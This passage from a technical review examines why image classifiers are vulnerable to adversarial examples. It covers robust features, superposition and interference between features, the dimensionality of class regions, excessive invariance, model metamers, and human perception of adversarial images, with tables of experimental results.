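Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training on the robust dataset gave a network with good accuracy and some robustness. They took this as evidence that removing non-robust features from the data is enough to make a network robust. The effect is much weaker against larger perturbations. Li and colleagues reported cases in which robust accuracy at 4/255 was only 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and compared the results with adversarial training:

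| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 3/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The attack was PGD towards a chosen target class, so a stronger attack could lower all the robust accuracies. The robust dataset helps a good deal at 3/255 but hardly at all at 8/255.

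Li and colleagues inferred that features alone can't explain adversarial vulnerability and that the model must contribute too. Crawford and colleagues found little evidence that bugs are the model's main contribution. Only 9.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 on the network trained on the robust dataset scored below 0.10. Most of the attacks changed features that the other networks also used, so non-robust features must have returned.

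To check this, they used the network trained on the robust dataset to generate another dataset in the same way. As in a non-robust dataset, the images looked like the random images they started from, not like the class they were labeled with. Crawford and colleagues attribute this to robust features being built from many non-robust ones. An image that contains a robust feature also contains the non-robust features that make it up, and a new network can learn to classify from those without combining them into the robust feature.

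## Many features stored in few dimensions

A network that relies on many predictive features may have few dimensions in which to store them. ResNet-18, a standard image network, computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from a layer of only 512 units. A network can store more features than a representation has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap, each active feature slightly changes the readings of others, which is called interference. Several researchers have proposed that adversarial perturbations work by adding up many small amounts of interference.

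### How features share dimensions

A layer with d units has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions. Directions that are almost orthogonal are far more plentiful, and the number that fit can grow exponentially with d. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how networks use this extra room. If feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and an activation aᵢ, the layer's activation vector h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Projecting h onto the direction of feature j gives

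vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the correct reading, and the sum is the interference.

Interference stays small when features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs. Most photographs contain no zebra and no lighthouse, so the features for these add nothing to the sum. A nonlinear readout can then remove what little interference remains. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

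h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b contains one bias per feature. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

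In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions of length 1 have an inner product of 0.31, so an active feature also raises the readouts of its two neighbours. A negative bias can cancel this. Suppose the directions have a squared length of 1.45 and every bias is −0.45. If one feature has a value of 1 and the rest are 0, the active feature's readout is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. The readout of each neighbour is 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45 = 0, and the other two readouts are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. The network therefore recovers all five values exactly from two numbers. The method fails if both neighbours of an absent feature are active, because the absent feature's readout is then 0.45. With 90% sparsity, this happens for only about 4% of inputs, so it adds little to the training loss.

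### Typical inputs and chosen inputs

Suppose a target feature has an inner product of 0.1 with each of 100 other features. On a typical input, three of these are active, with size 1 and random signs. Their interference is typically about 0.1 × √3, or 0.17, and can't exceed 0.3. A bias of −0.3 therefore removes it, and the target still has a readout of 0.7 when its own activation is 1.

An attacker can instead start from an input with none of these features and raise all 100 of them by 0.1. Each contributes 0.01 to the target's readout, so together they contribute 1.0. After the bias, the readout is 0.7, the same as if the target were fully present. As in the linear account, many small changes add up because they all have the right sign. Superposition also gives a reason why the readout responds to these features: they share the target's dimensions.

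If the 100 other directions are orthogonal to each other, the target's direction is a tenth of their sum, and 101 features fit into 100 dimensions. The layer's activations are then identical whether the other 100 features are all faintly present or only the target is fully present, so later layers must treat the two cases the same way. Treating both as the target is the right choice for the training distribution. If each of the 100 features is active in 3% of inputs, independently of the others, the probability that all are active together is about 10⁻¹⁵². The attack therefore uses a combination of features that the training data never contain, and a mistake on that combination adds nothing to the training loss. More data wouldn't help, as Elhage and colleagues note that superposition may remain the best solution even with infinite data.

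How much superposition helps an attacker depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. Suppose each feature is a separate input, as in these toy models. If no input may change by more than 0.1, the target's readout can move by 0.1 without superposition and by 1.1 with it. In the L2 norm, however, the 100 small changes have a combined length of 1, the same as changing the target directly from 0 to 1. The best mixture of the two moves the readout just as far with a length of 0.71, so superposition makes this L2 attack only 1.41 times as effective.

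The L2 advantage grows as the representation becomes more crowded. If n features are stored as unit vectors in m dimensions, a feature's squared inner products with all n features, including itself, add up to at least n/m on average, however the vectors are arranged. A perturbation of length ε can therefore move a typical readout by about ε√(n/m) or more. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is about 2.2 times as far as without superposition.

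### Interventions in toy models

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with L2 perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse data because ReLU outputs were zero 99% of the time and gave no gradient. The researchers therefore used WᵀW to calculate the best attack on each feature and chose the most harmful one. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable as a network without it. Vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension, measured as the sum of the squared weights in W divided by m.

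They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the perturbations were 80% as long as the input. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because they also found other explanations compelling.

Gorton and Lewis made a stronger case in August 2025, with one theoretical argument and three experiments. They argued that superposition could explain why perturbations look like noise, since an attack on one feature changes many unrelated ones. An attacker can also exploit superposition at every layer, because the false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

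In their first experiment, they trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was active from 10% to 100% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. Under the attack used by Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Under a gradient attack with added noise, vulnerability also rose overall but dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, and the overlap is negative, so ReLU can remove much of the interference.

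Varying sparsity changes the data as well as the network, so this experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argued that the change in the data should work against their result, because inputs with fewer active features leave fewer ReLU units open to an attack.

In the second experiment, Gorton and Lewis reversed the intervention by training toy networks on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. This made the networks more robust and reduced their features per dimension at a given sparsity. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some robust networks were more robust than their features per dimension would predict, so robustness depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

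### Evidence from ResNet-18

The third experiment used four ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet by other researchers, one normally and three adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The true features of such a network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. The autoencoders were limited to 8, 16 or 32 directions per input, and they reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, since more features and more overlap should make reconstruction harder.

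They said they had no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. One possible explanation is that adversarial training makes activations vary along fewer directions. A few dictionary entries would then reconstruct them well, whether or not the directions overlapped.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the dictionary directions that were active on clean and adversarial images:

| Layer | Clean images | Fast gradient sign method | PGD |
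|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD nearly tripled the count in the last stage, as we'd expect if it turns on many features at once. The single-step attack hardly changed it, a difference Gorton and Lewis attribute to PGD's greater strength. The counts don't show whether the extra features caused the wrong label or merely accompanied it.

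In *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) studied which parts of a network an adversarial image activates. They weighted each connection by the size of the signal it carried and extracted groups of strongly active connections. A separate classifier given only these groups recovered the true class of 70.3% to 83.4% of adversarial images in four small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Gebhart and colleagues concluded that the perturbations alter the activity caused by the original image and do not add the structure of the wrong class.

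This is consistent with an attack that leaves the strong features in place and shifts many weak ones, but also with almost any attack that uses a very small perturbation, since most of the original image's strong activity should survive. It also doesn't show what the weak changes are, and they could be interference or faint predictive features of the wrong class.

### Predicting attacks from feature geometry

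If interference causes adversarial examples, the overlaps between features should predict which perturbations work. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this prediction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). An earlier version appeared in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

Their toy task has k classes, and each input number is evidence for one class. The correct label is the class with the largest total, so they could recalculate it after any perturbation. A linear network compresses the inputs into m dimensions and then computes k logits. For an attack from class s to class t, the most effective L2 perturbation changes input i in proportion to

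vᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ)

where vᵢ is the direction in which input i moves the compressed representation, and wₜ and wₛ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes.

Suppose a two-dimensional space holds three classes, and each class uses the same direction for input and readout. Class 1 is (1, 0), class 2 is (0, 1) and class 3 is (0.71, 0.71). An attack from class 1 to class 2 moves along (−1, 1), which does not change the evidence for class 3, because (0.71, 0.71) · (−1, 1) = 0. If class 3 is (0.71, −0.71) instead, the product is −1.41, so the attack lowers the evidence for class 3 even though class 3 is neither the source nor the target.

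PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the predicted direction for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of zero. The agreement with PGD is not very surprising, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between the two logits, and PGD follows gradients. Two attacks that don't use the network's gradient are a better test, and their similarities with 90 classes were 0.79 and 0.55.

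The controls are stronger evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct one. Robust accuracy fell as they packed more classes into the same number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
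|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes can't account for most of the effect, because eight classes in two dimensions gave a robust accuracy of 11.1%, while ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%. More classes could still make the task harder to defend, even without superposition, because the two largest totals are closer together.

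The same account predicts when attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions in a representation together leaves their inner products unchanged, so two networks whose features differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Correlations in the data can push separately trained networks towards such a shared arrangement, because features that often occur together interfere most if they overlap. Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations and measured transfer between networks trained from different random starts. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, 33% when they occurred in pairs, and 98% when a cyclic pattern linked all the classes.

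### Which features adversarial training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) looks for the mechanism behind the reduction that Gorton and Lewis observed, using the same toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions. At four levels of sparsity, from 78% to 90%, the adversarially trained network dropped more features than the ordinary one. The features it kept tended to be closer to forming opposite pairs.

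In a second experiment, Adam Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. He called the large features robust and the small ones non-robust. At every sparsity level, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 small features. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels, so it could store them all.

The result is clean partly because of how he built the data. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a small feature never exceeded 0.2. An attacker could therefore change a small feature by several times its largest natural value, which leaves little reason to store it. The network also reconstructed its inputs rather than predicting labels, so "non-robust" here means weak, whereas Ilyas and colleagues defined it through a feature's correlation with a label.

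Even so, the experiment suggests a different reading of the ResNet-18 result. Adversarial training may make a network robust by removing fragile features, and superposition may then fall because fewer features remain. Robustness and lower superposition would then occur together even if the overlap between features had contributed little to the original vulnerability. Showing that superposition causes vulnerability in a real network requires changing the superposition and then measuring robustness, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge they had no way of doing.

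### Measuring superposition in a real network

Features per dimension is easy to calculate in a toy model, where the features are known. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a measure for other networks. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate pᵢ, the share of the total activation that belongs to dictionary direction i. The number of effective features is

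F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

and the measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units. If 100 directions have equal shares in a layer of 50 units, F is 100 and the superposition is 2. In toy models, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights.

However, F measures how evenly a network uses its features, not whether their directions overlap. Suppose one feature has half of the total activation and 100 others share the rest equally. F is then 20, so a layer of 50 units would score 20/50 = 0.4 and appear to have no superposition, although it stores 101 features. F also depends on the size of the dictionary and the sparsity penalty. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks measured in the same way rather than relying on the absolute values.

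In their comparisons, robustness did not always require less superposition. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features in two-class tasks, by up to a factor of two, and reduced it in ten-class tasks, by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper layers gained many.

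Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 networks had to separate 1,000 ImageNet classes, so their result may be a case of a demanding task forcing a network to drop features. The two studies also measured different things. A network could store more features and still become less vulnerable if it arranged them with less harmful overlap, as some of the robust toy networks seem to have done.

Autoencoders learn from activations on natural images, so their feature counts on adversarial images may be unreliable. Stevinson and colleagues checked this in a large vision transformer by replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The network had misclassified all the adversarial images before the replacement. It still misclassified 98% to 99% of them when the replacement was made at three of the layers tested, and 89% at the last. The reconstructions therefore kept most of what made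 the attacks work.

### Reducing overlap in an image classifier

Stevinson and colleagues changed superposition directly in one part of a real classifier. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the ten logits. With ten dimensions, the class directions don't have to overlap.

For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed towards each class and compared this with the overlaps in the bottleneck. One perturbation that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship". The table gives the average correlation between the pushes and the overlaps, excluding the source and target classes. Adversarial accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly under a PGD attack at 2/255.

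| Bottleneck dimensions | Mean overlap of class directions | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations support the predicted structure, though part of the pattern follows from the design. With two dimensions, the network computes all ten logits from the same two numbers, so any push towards one class has to move the others in a nearly fixed pattern.

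The accuracies are evidence that superposition in this layer isn't the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. Reducing the overlap to a fifth hardly changed adversarial accuracy. Of the images that the network first classified correctly, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on common corruptions rose along with clean accuracy while adversarial accuracy did not, so vulnerability isn't just due to a lack of capacity. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, since widening the bottleneck doesn't remove it.

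Features can also become crowded without a bottleneck. When the researchers increased weight decay in an ordinary CIFAR-10 transformer, the number of dimensions that contained 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the overlaps and the attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So the number of units in a layer can be a poor guide to how much room its features have.

### Vulnerability without superposition

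Linear classifiers are the clearest evidence that adversarial examples don't require superposition. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression model for 3s and 7s has a single weight vector and no layer where features share dimensions, yet the fast gradient sign method made it misclassify nearly every digit. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem with 10,000 weak features, each feature has its own input, but a small shift in all of them makes the most accurate classifier fail.

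In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, a network without superposition has no adversarial examples because it can compute the correct label from the evidence itself. Every input pattern that predicts the label is part of the label's definition. Photographs probably also contain predictive patterns that aren't part of the definition, and an attacker could still change these even if each had its own dimension. Stevinson and colleagues accordingly describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause and might be the main one, though their title makes a stronger claim.

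### Links to predictive features and the data manifold

Superposition could explain how a network turns a robust feature into a fragile one. A feature's readout is its true activation plus interference from other features, much like Goh's mixture of a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that the same feature can be robust if its direction is orthogonal to those of the other features that matter for the decision, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

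The relabelling experiment limits this explanation, however. Ilyas and colleagues' second network learned to recognise real cats from the perturbations, even with fixed targets. It couldn't have done so if the perturbations changed only unrelated features that happen to overlap with "cat". Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, which would explain the result if the overlapping features were themselves related to cats.

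Elhage and colleagues found a tendency in toy networks that could produce such overlaps. If features occurred together, the networks tended to store them at right angles when there was room and in similar directions when there was not. Features that rarely occurred together tended to get opposite directions. An attack that raises "cat" through overlapping features could therefore also raise features that accompany cats in the data and lower features that seldom do. The perturbation would then exploit interference and still contain patterns that predict the label.

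Superposition has a more direct link to the off-manifold account. Natural images don't activate features in the combinations that produce large interference, so Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks that exploit superposition to leave the data manifold. Superposition can also explain why separately trained networks are sensitive in the same off-manifold directions, which random leftover weights can't. The data determine how a network responds to each feature, and correlations in the data determine which features overlap. The network's response to a combination that never occurs in training then follows from what it learned about each feature separately.

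## How a network's class regions compare with human and animal perception

A network trained on photographs also assigns classes to combinations of features that no photograph contains. Earlier experiments found single inputs of this kind, such as noise images that a network labels with high confidence. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the whole set of inputs that a network confidently puts in a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class c:

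all images x for which p(c | x) > p₀

Here p(c | x) is the probability the network assigns to class c for image x, and p₀ is a threshold, usually 0.9. The perceptual manifold for "cat" contains every possible image that the network classifies as a cat with more than 90% confidence, whether or not a person would see a cat in it. Salvatore and colleagues propose that these sets have so many dimensions that every image is close to every class, and that this is why adversarial examples exist.

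### Estimating the dimension of a class region

Nobody can list all the images in such a region, so Salvatore and colleagues took samples. They started from random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then used gradient ascent on the pixels to raise the probability of the chosen class, keeping the values in that range, and stopped once the probability passed the threshold. They repeated this from fresh noise to collect up to a million samples.

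They estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary along different directions. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances along the principal directions of the samples, it equals

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Three directions with equal variance and no variance elsewhere give 3. One direction with a variance of 10 and ten with a variance of 1 give 20²/110, or only about 3.6, because the first direction has half the total variance.

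The two-nearest-neighbours method instead estimates dimension from local distances. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, the share of samples with a ratio above t is t^(−d), so the median ratio is 2^(1/d). This is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so for large regions the method gives only a lower bound.

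| Network | Pixel values per image | Class region, participation ratio | Class region, nearest neighbours | Photographs, participation ratio | Photographs, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |
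| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – | about 20 | – |

CLIP learns to give images and their captions similar representations, so it can score how well any image matches any text. Salvatore and colleagues defined the CLIP region for a prompt, such as "a photo of a bedroom", as all images whose representations have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the prompt's. The region for a prompt of random letters had about the same dimension as those for meaningful prompts, and samples from both looked like noise. The problem can therefore also occur in networks that are not trained on a fixed list of classes. However, the 0.6 threshold excludes most real photographs of the thing described, which typically score only about 0.3 with a simple matching prompt, while white noise scores about 0.25.

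### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with adversarial examples, Salvatore and colleagues calculated the distance from a random image to an idealised class region. The region is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point in the D-dimensional cube of possible images. The difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6, so each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's own dimensions, a random image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of this distance beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. The expected squared distance is therefore about

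(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. Salvatore and colleagues drew the radii at random between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. They chose this range so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid would have roughly the same volume as their estimate for the standard CIFAR-10 network's region.

With D = 3,072, the formula gives a squared distance of 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 256 for one with 1,536 dimensions. In simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives only 11 at full dimension because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Two random images have an expected squared distance of 512, so a random image is much closer to a full-dimensional ellipsoid of this size than to another random image.

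The result depends on the ellipsoid's size as well as its dimension. If every radius were 1, the squared distance at full dimension would be about 468, barely less than for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid. Even a squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of 7.1, about four times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows on a CIFAR-10 image. Extra dimensions can bring a region closer in this model, but not close enough to explain adversarial examples.

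### Evidence from 18 networks

If high-dimensional class regions cause adversarial examples, more robust networks should have regions of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. They found a clear negative correlation between dimension and robust accuracy, and the same trend in ImageNet networks. Even in the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the regions had a participation ratio of about 250 and a nearest-neighbours estimate of about 150, far above the values for photographs.

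They also measured how far the search moved from the starting noise before it reached a class. The squared distance was close to zero for the networks with the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for those with the lowest. The search may miss a closer point, so these figures are upper limits on the true distances. Starting from photographs gave slightly shorter distances, which correlated strongly with the distances from noise.

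Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. One network with a robust accuracy of 71.07% produced recognisable images of a horse, a dog and a deer from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% produced nothing recognisable, and its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can therefore become considerably more robust while at least one of its class regions still appears to fill nearly every dimension.

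Salvatore and colleagues compared the directions in which the samples varied most with those in which photographs vary most. The overlap was no greater than chance for standard networks and only slightly greater for the most robust ones, so the class regions of robust networks have a lower dimension but still vary in largely different ways from photographs.

### What the dimension estimates measure

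Every class region in these experiments, including those of robust networks, has as many dimensions as pixel space. This is because p(c | x) changes continuously with the pixels, so if an image's probability exceeds the threshold, the probability of every image close enough to it does too. An estimate of 250 dimensions therefore describes how the samples are spread out, which depends partly on how the search finds them.

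The starting noise has a large effect on the measured dimension. A million images of pure noise, with no gradient ascent, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the 3,060 reported for the standard network. At ImageNet size, the figure would be about 131,000, compared with over 130,000 for the ResNet-50. When gradient ascent barely changes the images, the samples keep the dimension of the noise they started from. If the search started from plain-coloured images instead, its samples from the same region would lie on a surface with at most three dimensions, because these images differ only in their amounts of red, green and blue, and basic gradient ascent adds no randomness.

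The comparison with people has a similar problem, because Salvatore and colleagues compare all the images a network accepts with photographs of the class, which are only some of the images people would accept. Adding faint, independent noise to every pixel of one cat photograph produces copies that people still see as cats, and these copies alone vary equally along all 3,072 directions. The human region for "cat" is therefore also full-dimensional by the definition used for networks.

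Full-dimensional regions can still have very different volumes. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has 2³⁰⁷² times the volume of a ball of radius 0.5. A region could also come close to every image while having little volume, if it consisted of thin threads running through the whole space. The samples show that the network accepts a vast variety of noise-like images that people would reject, but the dimension estimates don't determine what share of all images it accepts.

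The distances are stronger evidence. In a standard network, a tiny change to noise produces an image that the network confidently assigns to any chosen class, and the search from photographs gives much the same result. But this is the vulnerability that needs explaining, and dimension may not be its cause. Training a network to resist perturbations could move other classes farther from each image and also reduce the spread of the samples. The fixed confidence threshold of 90% may also contribute to the correlation. Robust networks typically have a confidence of only 60% to 70% on test images they label correctly, while standard networks often exceed 95%, so the threshold is stricter for robust networks and may select a smaller part of what they recognise. A causal test would have to reduce the dimension directly and then measure robustness.

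### Changes that a network ignores

A class region can also be too large because it includes clear pictures of something else. This is the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example: the content changes and the network doesn't respond. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call the result an invariance-based adversarial example. For an image x, it is a different image x* with

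G(x*) = G(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

where G is the output of the network or of one of its layers, and o is the label that a person would give.

To find such images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can be run backwards to recover the image exactly. The first 1,000 numbers are the logits for the ImageNet classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The new image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

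The network mislabelled 29.5% of the ImageNet validation images, about the same as two widely used networks, ResNet-18 (30.43%) and VGG19 (28.7%). When Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient descent to match the logits of an ordinary 152-layer ResNet, they again found images with very different content and nearly the same logits.

Some loss of information is unavoidable because a full-size image has 150,528 pixel values and the network has only 1,000 logits. An image can generally change in 149,528 independent directions without affecting the logits. People also ignore many changes, such as a shift in lighting. The experiment is worrying because the directions that don't affect the logits include changes to the object itself.

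Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss. Once a few features predict the label, as red stitching does for a baseball, the loss is low and training doesn't push the network to learn the rest of the object. As a remedy, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from the numbers the first one didn't use, and trained the network to make this second classifier fail. This pushes information about the class into the logits. They proved that, under certain assumptions about how the data shift, the logits then keep all the available information about the label.

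Protection against small perturbations can make this opposite error worse. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to resist perturbations up to a set size were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended networks, even when the changes stayed within that limit. A network that keeps its label for every allowed change will be wrong whenever one of those changes alters what the picture shows.

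### Images and sounds that only a network recognises

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer, such as two mixtures of light that appear to be the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a layer's activations for a photograph, then started from white noise and changed it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations. They kept the resulting image only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of random pairs of natural images match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

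Matching one layer also matches all the later layers, because each computes its output from the one before. If a network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise an object, people should be able to recognise the original object in every metamer, even if the metamer looks different from the original image. Feather and colleagues therefore asked people to assign each image to one of 16 categories.

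Metamers are images synthesised to produce nearly the same activations in a network layer as a photograph does. Twenty-two people tried to recognise metamers made from five standard ImageNet networks, and 21 people did the same for five networks trained on larger datasets. Metamers from early layers still resembled the original photographs, but people's recognition fell from layer to layer and was near chance for the last ones. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as accurately as the photographs.

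Feather and colleagues also made metamers for two speech-recognition networks and asked 20 people to identify the middle word of each clip from a list of 793. Recognition again dropped sharply for metamers made from the late layers. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, so supervised learning isn't the sole cause.

Feather and colleagues, like Salvatore and colleagues, started their search from noise, which may favour noise-like results. This matters less here because a single unrecognisable metamer is enough to prove that a network ignores something people need. Feather and colleagues also tried other search methods, and recognition remained poor. However, a network could pass this test and still respond to changes that people ignore, as networks do with ordinary adversarial examples.

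Feather and colleagues found that some changes to a network made its metamers more recognisable to people without making the network more robust to adversarial perturbations. People also tended to recognise a network's metamers better when other networks did. This suggests that much of the mismatch with human perception comes from peculiarities of individual networks rather than from something all networks share and people lack.

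### Brief glimpses of adversarial images

The comparison so far assumes that people are robust, which is hard to test directly because an attacker can't calculate the gradient of a person's perception. The nearest substitute is to make adversarial examples for networks and test whether they transfer to people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because perturbations that fool many networks transfer better. They gave each network an initial layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does.

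Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 participants each image for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing. The participants then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The perturbations were visible because their limit was 32/255 in the L-infinity norm, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. As a control, the researchers added the same perturbations upside down. Flipping them preserved their size and texture but changed the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of the images.

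Most participants made more mistakes on the adversarial images:

| Pair of classes | Participants | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than on images with flipped perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, probably based on the same data. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for the adversarial perturbations than for the flipped ones.

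Part of this effect could arise because some perturbations cover an important part of the object, while their flipped versions cover a different part. When 50 other people classified cats and dogs with no time limit, they still misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls.

Another of Elsayed and colleagues' tests avoids this problem by making both answers wrong. For example, participants might see an aeroplane that had been perturbed towards "dog" and choose between cat and dog. In all three groups, they chose the target class more often than chance. Hiding parts of an aeroplane wouldn't make it look more like a dog than a cat, so the perturbations must have contained something that people associate with the target. This shows that networks and people share some features, at least when people have very little time. Participants with unlimited time generally recognised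 the original object, so the result doesn't show that people are as easy to fool as networks.

### Guessing a network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can identify the label a network gives an adversarial image. In the first of eight experiments, they showed 200 people 48 fooling images of the kind that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for AlexNet. For each image, participants guessed which of two labels was the network's, with the other drawn at random from the rest of the set. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and did better than chance on 45 of the images.

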